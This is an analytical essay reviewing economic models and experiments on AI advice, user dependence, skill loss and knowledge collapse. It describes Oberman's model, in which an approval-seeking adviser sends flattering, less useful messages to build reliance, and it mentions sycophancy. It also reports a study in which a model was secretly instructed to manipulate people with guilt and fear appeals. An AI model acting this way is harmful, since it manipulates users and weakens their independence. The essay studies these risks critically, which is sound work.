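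Lock-in by itself therefore need not make customers poorer, but this result is fragile. Suppose a year of disuse makes her forget the tax categories, so moving would now cost her $150. By the same reasoning, the first-year price should be minus $50. But a company that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and left, so the price probably stops at zero. In year two the company can charge almost $250, if the service is worth that much to her, and she pays about $50 more in total than if moving were free. The example seems relevant to AI assistants that people start using for free.

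Companies may also spend the profit they expect on advertising, which does nothing for the customer, or concentrate on their own locked-in customers and leave their rivals' customers alone. Some deliberately raise switching costs. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other firms' blades would not fit. He concludes that switching costs usually raise profits and harm customers, although in 2005 he found little convincing evidence from real markets about the effect on profits. Companies often have to charge old and new customers the same price, which limits the harm. If a company sets a high price to exploit its old customers, a newcomer can undercut it for the new ones.

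### Habits

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) modelled a customer who wants a product more the more she uses it, whereas Klemperer's customer only pays more to leave. Each person has a stock of past consumption that grows with use and partly fades over time. They call a person potentially addicted if using more today leads her to use more later. By this definition people can be addicted to jogging, music or religion as well as to heroin, so an addiction may be good for them.

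If past use has a strong enough effect, there is a tipping point. Someone whose stock starts a little below it gradually moves towards quitting, while someone who starts a little above it uses more and more. Becker and Murphy thought this could explain why few people smoke only a little.

In this theory, the addict plans her own consumption, knowing what it will do to her, and people who give little weight to the future are more prone to harmful addictions. With an AI adviser, the adviser may do the planning instead of the user. Harmful dependence then becomes more likely when the planner gives more weight to the future.

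### An adviser that can only talk

Some researchers have proposed making a powerful AI system safe by letting it do nothing except answer questions. People could always ignore the answers, but the proposal's weakness is that they act on them. Oberman (2026) models this problem in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, where people ignore the AI's advice less and less over time.

In his everyday example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later her goals have not changed, but she follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone.

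Let e be her reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. If e is 0.3, she does what the adviser recommends three times in ten and what she would have done anyway the other seven times. Reliance in the next round is

(1 − d)e + h(1 − e).

Here d is decay, the share of her reliance that fades each round, and h is build-up, the share of her remaining independence that a reliance-building message removes. For an ordinary helpful answer, h is zero. If the adviser sends a reliance-building message every round, with h at 0.1 and d at 0.05, her reliance rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.185, and levels off at h/(h + d), or two thirds. Without decay, it would approach 1.

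The adviser's reward in each round is the user's approval. Oberman gives it two options. It can send the most helpful answer, or it can send a message that is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful, which builds reliance. Three more numbers decide which is better:

- c is the approval it gives up now by sending the building message.
- a is the approval it gains per unit of reliance in each round, because a user who already defers to the adviser questions its answers less and rates them higher.
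- g is its patience, the weight it gives to approval one round later compared with approval now. A g of 0.95 makes the next round count 95 percent as much as this one, the round after that about 90 percent, and so on.

Patience here means only how far ahead the adviser's training or deployment makes later approval count.

Now start from no reliance and compare one building message with one ordinary answer. The building message costs c at once. In the next round reliance is higher by h, which is worth a·h in approval. In each later round the extra reliance has shrunk by a factor of (1 − d), and the adviser discounts it by another factor of g. The total gain is

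g·a·h × [1 + g(1 − d) + g²(1 − d)² + …] = g·a·h / (1 − g(1 − d)).

The message pays if this is larger than c. Multiplying out gives g·a·h > c − c·g(1 − d), and collecting the terms in g gives

g > c / (a·h + c(1 − d)).

An adviser less patient than this threshold always does best by answering helpfully, and the user's initial reliance fades if there is any decay. A more patient adviser does better by building reliance. The two cases can have the same user, adviser abilities and reward for each answer, and differ only in how much weight the adviser gives to later approval.

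Oberman's user is at risk when her adviser is patient, unlike the addict in Becker and Murphy's model, who is at risk when she herself is impatient. In the building phase, the adviser gives up something now to profit later from a user who will be less able to leave, much like a firm offering a low introductory price in Klemperer's model. But Oberman's adviser has no rivals, so nothing forces it to pass any of the later gain back to the user.

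### The example in numbers

Oberman's main example sets a = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.01 and d = 0. Each building message removes a hundredth of the user's remaining independence, and the reliance never fades. The threshold is 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.909.

At a patience of 0.95, the adviser loses 0.1 by sending the first building message and gets back 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.19, so it gains overall. Each later message returns less because the user has less independence left to lose. With reliance at e, the return is 0.19 × (1 − e), which falls to 0.1 when e is about 0.47. Each message removes 1 percent of the remaining independence, so the adviser reaches that point after 64 rounds. From then on it gives only helpful answers, and the user keeps following its advice almost half the time.

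Now suppose that something resets reliance to zero at the end of each session. A building message then earns approval only for the rest of the session. In a session of n rounds, the first message returns

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(n−1)).

This comes to about 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16. The cost is 0.1, so building pays in sessions of 16 rounds and not in sessions of 15. The same calculation for longer sessions gives:

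| Length of session | Return on the first building message | Building messages worth sending | Highest reliance reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.097 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 rounds | 0.102 | 1 | 1 percent |
| 30 rounds | 0.147 | 12 | 11 percent |
| 100 rounds | 0.189 | 54 | 42 percent |
| No reset | 0.19 | 64 | 47 percent |

A 16-round session is just long enough for the adviser to build any reliance. It sends a single reliance-building message and gains about 0.002 in approval. Substantial reliance takes much longer relationships, which companies make possible when they give their assistants lasting memory.

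### How much the person can lose

Suppose each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and that she discounts later rounds by the same g. Oberman compares what she could secure with no adviser to what she can secure if the adviser behaves as badly as possible while her reliance stays at e. The difference is at most

e / (1 − g)².

In each round the adviser can divert at most a share e of her behaviour. From one diversion she can lose at most everything she could still have gained, which is 1/(1 − g). Summing over the discounted rounds multiplies this by 1/(1 − g) again, so her total loss is at most e/(1 − g)².

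The formula is informative when reliance is small. With g at 0.95, the most she could ever have is 20, and a reliance e of 0.02 puts at most 8 of that at risk. Once e passes 0.05, the formula gives a limit above 20, which is uninformative because she could never lose more than 20 anyway. At the example's final reliance of 0.47, it gives about 190.

In each round of the example, the user chooses between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. Alone, she always picks the hard task. An adviser that always pushes the easy one succeeds in a share e of rounds, so her expected value falls from 1 to exactly 1 − e per round. By the time building stops, her expected value is about 0.53 per round.

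These are worst cases. An adviser that always recommended the hard task would not make her worse off, but Oberman would still say she had lost power, because she could not resist if the advice changed. He takes this idea from Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination.

The reward in the example also gives the adviser no reason to push the easy task once doing so no longer builds reliance, because recommending the hard task would earn the same approval. The model therefore explains why an approval-seeking adviser might make someone dependent, but not why it would then use that dependence against her. That requires another motive, such as payment from a sponsor for recommendations.

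### Safeguards and limits

A single check before release can confirm that people hardly follow a system's advice, but it doesn't stop their reliance from growing later. Oberman finds that a fixed limit on influence, which the conversation cannot raise, restricts what the person can lose from then on, though the adviser may still gain by building reliance up to that limit. A short enough memory removes the adviser's reason to build reliance. Neither measure repairs harm already done. A limit on influence also blocks good advice, and a short memory loses useful continuity.

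The result about memory depends on the model's assumption that a user's reliance returns to zero when a session ends. A company can't erase a user's habit of following its system's recommendations by deleting what the system remembers about her. If she comes back as trusting as she left, the system keeps most of the influence it had gained.

Oberman calls his equation a caricature, and it does use a single number to represent a great deal. A person may follow an assistant's directions without thinking but ignore its opinions about her marriage. He also leaves out the possibility that she uses the advice in her own reasoning. A driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, neither obeying nor ignoring the adviser. A model that can't represent this will tend to overestimate what people lose by listening to advice.

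Other omissions make the danger look smaller. The model assumes that the user's skill at acting alone stays constant, however rarely she uses it. In the example, if disuse reduced the value of her own choices from 1 to 0.8, she could count on about 0.42 per round at the end instead of 0.53, and resetting her reliance would not restore the skill. Her preferences also stay constant, so the model excludes an adviser that changes her tastes until she prefers the easy task.

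The assumption that building reliance lowers approval is doubtful for a different reason. The driver in Oberman's illustration came to rely on the directions because they were good. If good answers build reliance, c is zero and building reliance benefits an adviser with any patience above zero, but the adviser does it by being useful. Flattery can also please people immediately, as OpenAI's sycophantic 2025 update seems to have done. In that case c would be negative, and even an adviser that cared only about the current round would flatter, so shortening its memory would not help. Oberman's threshold matters for messages that users like slightly less now but that make them more dependent later, and it isn't clear how common those are.

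Nobody has measured a, c, h or d for a real assistant, and the conclusions are sensitive to them. If reliance built up ten times faster, at 0.1 per message, the threshold would fall from 0.909 to 0.5. If reliance instead faded by 10 percent a round, the threshold would rise to 1, and no adviser that discounted the future at all would find it worthwhile to build reliance. A real assistant may also not be patient in the model's sense, because training that scores each reply separately does not directly reward approval ten conversations later. The company may be the patient party if it keeps adjusting its assistant to increase subscription renewals, since those adjustments do give weight to later approval.

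### A society that learns less

Oberman's model covers one person and one adviser. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a whole society that takes AI advice. Nobody exploits anybody in this model, and each person gains from advice when she uses it, but society can still end up worse off, as in gradual disempowerment.

One model distinguishes general knowledge from knowledge of one's own situation. An investor needs to understand how shares and bonds work, and also how much risk she can bear and when she will need the money. She usually learns both through the same effort, and a little of the general knowledge she gains reaches other people. But she studies to improve her own decisions and doesn't consider the benefit to others. If an AI system tells her what suits her situation, she has less reason to study, and other people lose her small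 contribution.

Acemoglu and colleagues also use programmers as an example. An engineer who tracks down a rare fault mainly wants her own system to work again. If she posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, she helps many others but gains little herself. The paper cites evidence that activity on the site fell as people turned to AI tools. This fits the model, although the decline may partly reflect fewer repeated questions.

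General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so each generation has to add to it. Let K be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the general facts, L what the present generation's learning adds, and v how much the world changes in between. The next generation's stock, K′, follows from

1/K′ = 1/(K + L) + v.

With K at 4 and v at 0.05, an L of 1 keeps the stock constant, since 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI advice halves L, the next generation starts with a stock of about 3.7. L then falls again, because that generation has less reason to learn. An investor who doesn't understand what a bond is, for example, gains little from knowing her own circumstances.

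The decline may stop by itself, because a smaller stock takes less effort to maintain. At a K of 2, an L of only 0.22 is enough. Whether it stops depends on how strongly people cut back their learning when learning pays less, which economists call the elasticity of effort. When K is close to zero:

1. The learning needed to maintain the stock shrinks in proportion to K².
2. The reward for learning shrinks in proportion to the square root of K.
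3. If the elasticity is E, learning itself shrinks in proportion to K^(E/2).
4. Learning therefore falls faster than the amount needed when E/2 is greater than 2, or in other words when E is greater than 4.

An elasticity of 4 means that a 10 percent fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Above 4, the model has a tipping point like Becker and Murphy's: a society keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI advice raises the amount a society needs to start with, and beyond a certain accuracy every society loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at the start.

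When the elasticity is below 4, this trap disappears, but better advice still reduces the stock of general knowledge. Under a further technical assumption, people's long-run welfare first rises and then falls as the advice becomes more accurate, with or without the trap. It falls because improving advice that is already good brings smaller gains, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm.

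In the basic model, sharing what people learn more widely always helps. Acemoglu and colleagues also derive the best policy for a regulator when the trap exists. If the stock is already too low, the regulator would suppress personalised AI advice for a time so that people start learning again, then permanently limit its accuracy by adding random errors. A government would probably struggle to tell patients that it had made their medical advice worse for the sake of later generations. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls the remedy politically infeasible.

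The same critique objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, on which the basic model's results largely depend. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection with an extension in which AI systems add their own discoveries. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it. They accept that AI can make new discoveries where a computer can check the result, as in formal proofs and the search for faster algorithms. The threat to general knowledge is probably smaller in those fields than where checking is slow. A total collapse of knowledge looks like the least realistic part of the model, and a gradual decline seems more plausible.

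The elasticity of effort is a harder problem, because the trap depends on it and, as the critique points out, nobody has measured it. It also varies with institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that effort is less elastic in medicine, where professional rules require years of training regardless of how much a student values it. If so, examinations and compulsory training protect general knowledge even when students see no point in them.

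Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next generation. In real societies, older people live alongside younger ones, and some keep learning and teaching even when they no longer benefit from it. Robbins argues that including them would change the model's stability results. Their presence seems likely to at least slow a decline, though it would help less if the older generation had also learned from AI systems.

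A companion model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, treats AI as a way to pool people's beliefs. They find that pooling can reliably improve what a society learns if the system updates slowly, but not if it updates too quickly. Systems trained on local or specialised information do better, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

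## Experiments on skill, effort and judgement after AI help

Nobody has measured how fast reliance on a real assistant builds up, but researchers have run simpler experiments. They give people AI help with a task, then take it away and compare their performance with that of people who never had help. In most of these experiments, the people who had help did worse. Other researchers leave the AI in place and make it give wrong answers, to see whether people notice.

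### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half of them had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model every solution in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get the right one immediately. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

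People earned the same however many problems they solved, and they could press a button to skip any problem. Because a wrong answer cost nothing, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, independent of ability. That is probably too neat, since people who expect to fail have less reason to try. The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading questions of the kind found in American college entrance tests. These are the results for the three final problems in each experiment:

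| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could pass that test without understanding fractions by copying its answers. This test and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. This could account for the whole gap in solve rates. If the people who were dropped solved none of the final problems, both full groups averaged about 55 percent.

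For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 667 people and gave them three easy problems before anyone had AI. They dropped those who got all three wrong or failed an attention check, and this time lost about 12 percent of each group. Because losing a sidebar might itself be distracting, they also gave the comparison group one, containing worked examples these people had already seen, and removed it before the final problems. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. The difference in skip rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

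In the reading experiment, both gaps were significant, although only 168 people remained after exclusions. The evidence that people solved fewer problems after AI help is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they gave up more easily is weaker because it rests on the flawed first experiment and the small third one.

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61 percent who mainly wanted answers solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. The 27 percent who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, much like the comparison group. But people chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues warn that the pattern may not be causal. The remaining 12 percent, who said they had not used the AI at all, solved 89 percent of the final problems, against 77 percent in the comparison group, which had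 not used AI either. Presumably those who chose not to use the AI were better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and a pretest of three easy problems was too crude to pick this up.

Missed practice probably explains part of the gap. The comparison group had just spent about ten minutes doing fractions by hand, and one of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one. Liu and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms, which the experiments didn't test. People who get used to instant answers may come to feel that ordinary effort takes too long, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out that they could have solved it. They also present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but sessions of about 15 minutes are too short to support that. At most, the results support the first of the four claims, that use creates dependence.

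### A term of school mathematics

Liu's participants had little reason to care about fractions. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school whose marks in the experiment counted towards their grades. In each of four 90-minute sessions in the autumn term of 2023, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways:

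- with textbooks and notes only
- with GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time, running on OpenAI's GPT-4
- with GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

Students with textbooks earned about 28 percent of the marks on the practice problems. Students with GPT Base earned about 42 percent, and those with GPT Tutor about 65 percent. On the exam, the textbook classes earned 32 percent and the GPT Base classes about 27 percent, which is 17 percent lower in relative terms. The GPT Tutor classes did about as well as the textbook classes. The loss from GPT Base is about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary), almost exactly what Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment.

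Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch", copying answers without working through the material. Another possible explanation for the harm is that the chatbot taught students its mistakes. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its errors lowered practice scores a great deal, but students did not do clearly worse on an exam problem when the chatbot had tended to make errors of logic on the matching practice problem. If copying was the main cause, a more accurate model would not solve the problem, and it could make copying more attractive. In Liu's study, GPT-5 had the right answers and its users still did worse afterwards.

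The results for GPT Tutor are encouraging, with some reservations. It had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so the experiment can't show whether having them or withholding them mattered more. It more than doubled practice scores. Its users believed they had also done better on the exam than students who had practised with a textbook, but they had not. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less. If students can't tell which kind of help harms them, they have little reason to choose the more demanding one. A school can require GPT Tutor during lessons, when a teacher is watching the laptops, but students doing homework can ask any chatbot for the answer.

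### Learning a new tool at work

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was able to write full solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

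The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper gives as 17 percent, although it is nearer 15. The effect is large, about three quarters of a standard deviation, but its true size is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But everyone with AI completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

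The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. Shen and Tamkin, who did the research at Anthropic, note that programmers need debugging skills to supervise code written by AI. Experience didn't seem to protect people, since participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

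Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. The four who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to check and repair their code. They took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent, the worst result on both counts. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, taking 22 minutes and scoring 65 percent. Two people let the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code. They scored highest, averaging 86 percent. The groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so these results are better grounds for another experiment than for advice on how to use AI.

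The early trials of this experiment show how hard it has become to stop participants from using AI. In the first trial, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a recruitment service that let them record participants' screens. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked people not to use other tools, but it is hard to know how many used them anyway, or which way that would bias the results.

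In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 university graduates puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants first worked alone, then had a 20-minute period in which some could request help from a simulated AI, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Solving a puzzle earned one point.

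The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order is only weak evidence that help gets in the way of learning, because the difference between cheap help and none passes only a lenient statistical test, and all three groups were about equally accurate in the final period. The group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help.

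Wu and colleagues also report that people who asked for help did worse afterwards than people who didn't, and that time spent working alone predicted improvement better than the number of requests did. Both findings have the same weakness as Liu's comparison of answer-seekers and hint-seekers, because people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help. People's scores with AI also overstated how well they later did alone, which is a more useful result for teachers and employers.

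### When help did no harm

Some experiments have found no loss after AI help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports a study of 274 people in which those given mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for those given no help. Hints written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made decisions in a changing situation. AI improved their decisions while they had it, and the researchers detected neither a loss nor a benefit afterwards.

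The results depend heavily on what the comparison group does. People who are stuck and have no help learn little, so hints look good by comparison. Liu's comparison group saw the correct solution after every mistake, and Bastani's had textbooks and notes, so both groups could learn without AI. The results also depend on the kind of help, because a hint leaves the student with some of the work, whereas a chatbot that will answer anything may leave none.

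Trattner adds that someone can learn less with AI than by practising alone and still end up more capable than before. Wu's participants improved, and Shen and Tamkin's knew nothing about Trio at the start. In Liu's second experiment, the answer-seekers' solve rate fell by 11 points between the pretest and the final problems, but the final problems were harder. These experiments are therefore better evidence that AI help can stop people acquiring a skill than that it takes away one they already have.

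### Beyond the first few minutes

The researchers assigned people or classes at random, so they can say with some confidence that access to AI caused the differences, except in Liu's first experiment. But they tested people almost immediately after the help ended, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Bastani's experiment ran over a term, but each exam came straight after the practice it tested. Trattner proposes looking for a lasting effect by testing people after a delay, on new material, and comparing them with others who spent the same time practising without AI. A drop in performance when a tool is removed shows that the tool was useful, but it is weak evidence that its users have lost any skill.

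The evidence over longer periods is less secure. Trattner cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that taking up AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. This resembles the pattern in Turkey. But the study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so its estimate is reliable only if early adopters would otherwise have progressed much like later ones.

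These experiments also provide little evidence about whether experts lose skills they have practised for years. Someone with 20 years of experience might lose very little in a term, or might lose a lot over a decade. Research on pilots that Trattner cites gives some reason for concern. It found that flying skills get worse when pilots rarely practise them, especially mental skills such as navigating and remembering procedures. A study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies addresses the question more directly, but it compared periods before and after the AI was introduced and did not assign doctors at random.

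### Following wrong answers

People can also fail to use the skills they still have. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands over a particular task, such as a calculation, but keeps thinking about the problem. They ran three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School with 1,372 people in all, using questions designed to make a wrong answer come to mind first. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

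Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation. The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, about a third of them without the chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half of the questions and followed its advice 93 percent of the time when it was right and 80 percent when it was wrong. People without the chatbot answered 46 percent of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71 percent correctly where it was set to be right and 32 percent where it was set to be wrong, including the questions on which they didn't consult it.

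The figure of 80 percent overstates the effect, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway. People working alone already got 54 percent of the questions wrong, and the faulty advice raised this by 14 percentage points. Since people consulted the chatbot on about 53 percent of those questions, the faulty advice seems to have turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of consultations. Overall, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, but its users still did slightly better than people working alone, with about 51 percent correct. On these numbers, they would have done as well as people working alone even if the chatbot had been right on only 36 percent of questions. Relying on it was therefore not foolish on average, though it led to bad results on particular questions.

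The effect on confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of an answer are unlikely to check it. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. The students in Bastani's study had also misjudged how much they were learning.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each question. The time limit lowered people's accuracy from 47 to 33 percent when they worked without the chatbot, but they followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72 percent of the time) as without it (75 percent).

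The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others, but they still followed it more often than not. Because they received both payment and feedback, it isn't clear which helped. Feedback may have mattered a good deal, because it was the only way to find out that this chatbot was unusually unreliable.

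Payment and feedback also raised people's accuracy when they worked alone, from 42 to 64 percent. Accuracy rose from 31 to 46 percent with wrong advice from the chatbot, and from 69 to 81 percent with right advice. It still depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right, as the gap between right and wrong advice fell only from about 38 points to 36.

Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answers people gave, so a participant who thought hard about the bat and ball, decided on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because they checked more carefully or because they already knew the answer. Participants also had no particular reason to expect that someone had instructed the chatbot to mislead them. Like the lawyers who filed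 invented cases, they relied too much on AI without necessarily having lost the ability to check it. The third experiment suggests that many still had that ability and used it when they had an incentive to.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

A reasonable objection is that doing worse without a tool may not matter if people will nearly always have it. Few drivers worry that they can't find their way without satellite navigation, and a calculator can do most of Liu's fraction problems. On this view, taking the AI away before the test creates a situation that seldom arises, and researchers should measure how well people work with the tools they will use.

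Liu and colleagues reply that calculators and navigation systems do narrow jobs, while AI can take on almost any problem and rarely refuses. They also argue that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even if they never add fractions by hand again. This second argument is a good reason to protect practice in schools, but it matters much less for adults who are long past learning algebra.

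Ibrahim and colleagues give a better reply, which is that language models still make mistakes and people need the skills at stake to notice them. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging, which fits this reply. People also often leave the approach to a problem to an AI assistant, whereas with a calculator they still decide what to calculate. The argument about mistakes weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

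Even a perfectly reliable system could leave people facing a higher price, as the shopkeeper does. Drivers mostly avoid this problem because they can easily switch to another navigation app.

Pilots still use autopilots, but Bastani and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator has advised them to do so as little as possible, so that they keep the skills they need when an autopilot fails. This compromise could work elsewhere if people knew which skills would be dangerous to lose. For other skills, the objection seems right.

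Researchers could test the objection directly by training some people with AI and others without it, then giving both groups an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes and comparing how many each group catches. None of these experiments did this. If the people trained with AI caught just as many mistakes, the objection would be much stronger. It would be weaker if AI help made people give up sooner on unrelated tasks, an effect nobody attributes to calculators. Liu and colleagues measured persistence only on the same kind of problem that the AI had just been solving.

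## Experiments on manipulation and flattery by AI systems

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers at random, so nobody stood to gain when people believed them. In other experiments, researchers have given an AI system a hidden aim, such as selling a particular product, and measured how far people go along with it. The results bear on only part of the third of the four claims, that someone or something exploits dependence. They show that AI systems can steer people, but they do not test the exploitation of people who already depend on a system, because most participants had no history with the one they used and talked to it for only a few minutes.

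### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Suppose the company behind the shopkeeper's assistant wants her to buy its premium plan. The assistant persuades her if it describes the plan accurately and she weighs the price against the hours the plan would save, but it manipulates her if it invents a deadline or exaggerates her risk of a fine. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call the false deadline a process harm, because it bypasses her judgement whether or not she buys. An outcome harm occurs only if she buys the plan and it is bad for her.

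Either harm can occur without the other. She might choose a plan that suits her because of the false deadline, or one that doesn't because of an honest argument. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it does not cover many process harms.

### A model with instructions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). Everyone began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, a British participant might say whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose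 between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works quickly but leaves some users groggy and a slower one that doesn't. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three groups:

- The first group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, with secret instructions to win them over to one side by using manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear.
- The second group talked to the same model with the same kind of secret goal, but with no instruction to manipulate and an instruction not to deceive.
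- The third group had no chatbot and read cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards people gave their opinion again and decided what to do with some bonus money. They could donate it to a campaign group, stake it on their investment plan, or give it up for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups and supplements did not exist, but participants learned that only at the end. The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who had started on the opposite side from the model or the cards, and the share of everyone who committed money:

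| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where both versions beat the cards on both outcomes. In public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the version instructed to manipulate beat the cards, and only on opinions. The health cards were written as customer reviews, which may have been unusually convincing, and participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect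 that safety training made the model duller on medical subjects.

Participants' opinions changed more than what they did with their money. Even the finance result is ambiguous, because participants staked the bonus on whatever plan they had settled on. Talking to the model may have made them more confident in their plans without making them more likely to do what it told them.

The comparison with cards also can't separate the effects of manipulation from those of ordinary conversation, because no group talked to a chatbot that argued openly and honestly. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments could have produced the same changes. Comparing the two chatbot groups is more informative. In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies, compared with 8.8 percent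 for the model given only a hidden goal. Yet no policy outcome differed significantly between the two groups.

More manipulation did seem to help in some other cases. The manipulating version changed more minds on health, and on finance it was better at strengthening the views of people who already agreed with it. But the researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown how much more manipulative the model was in the health and finance ones.

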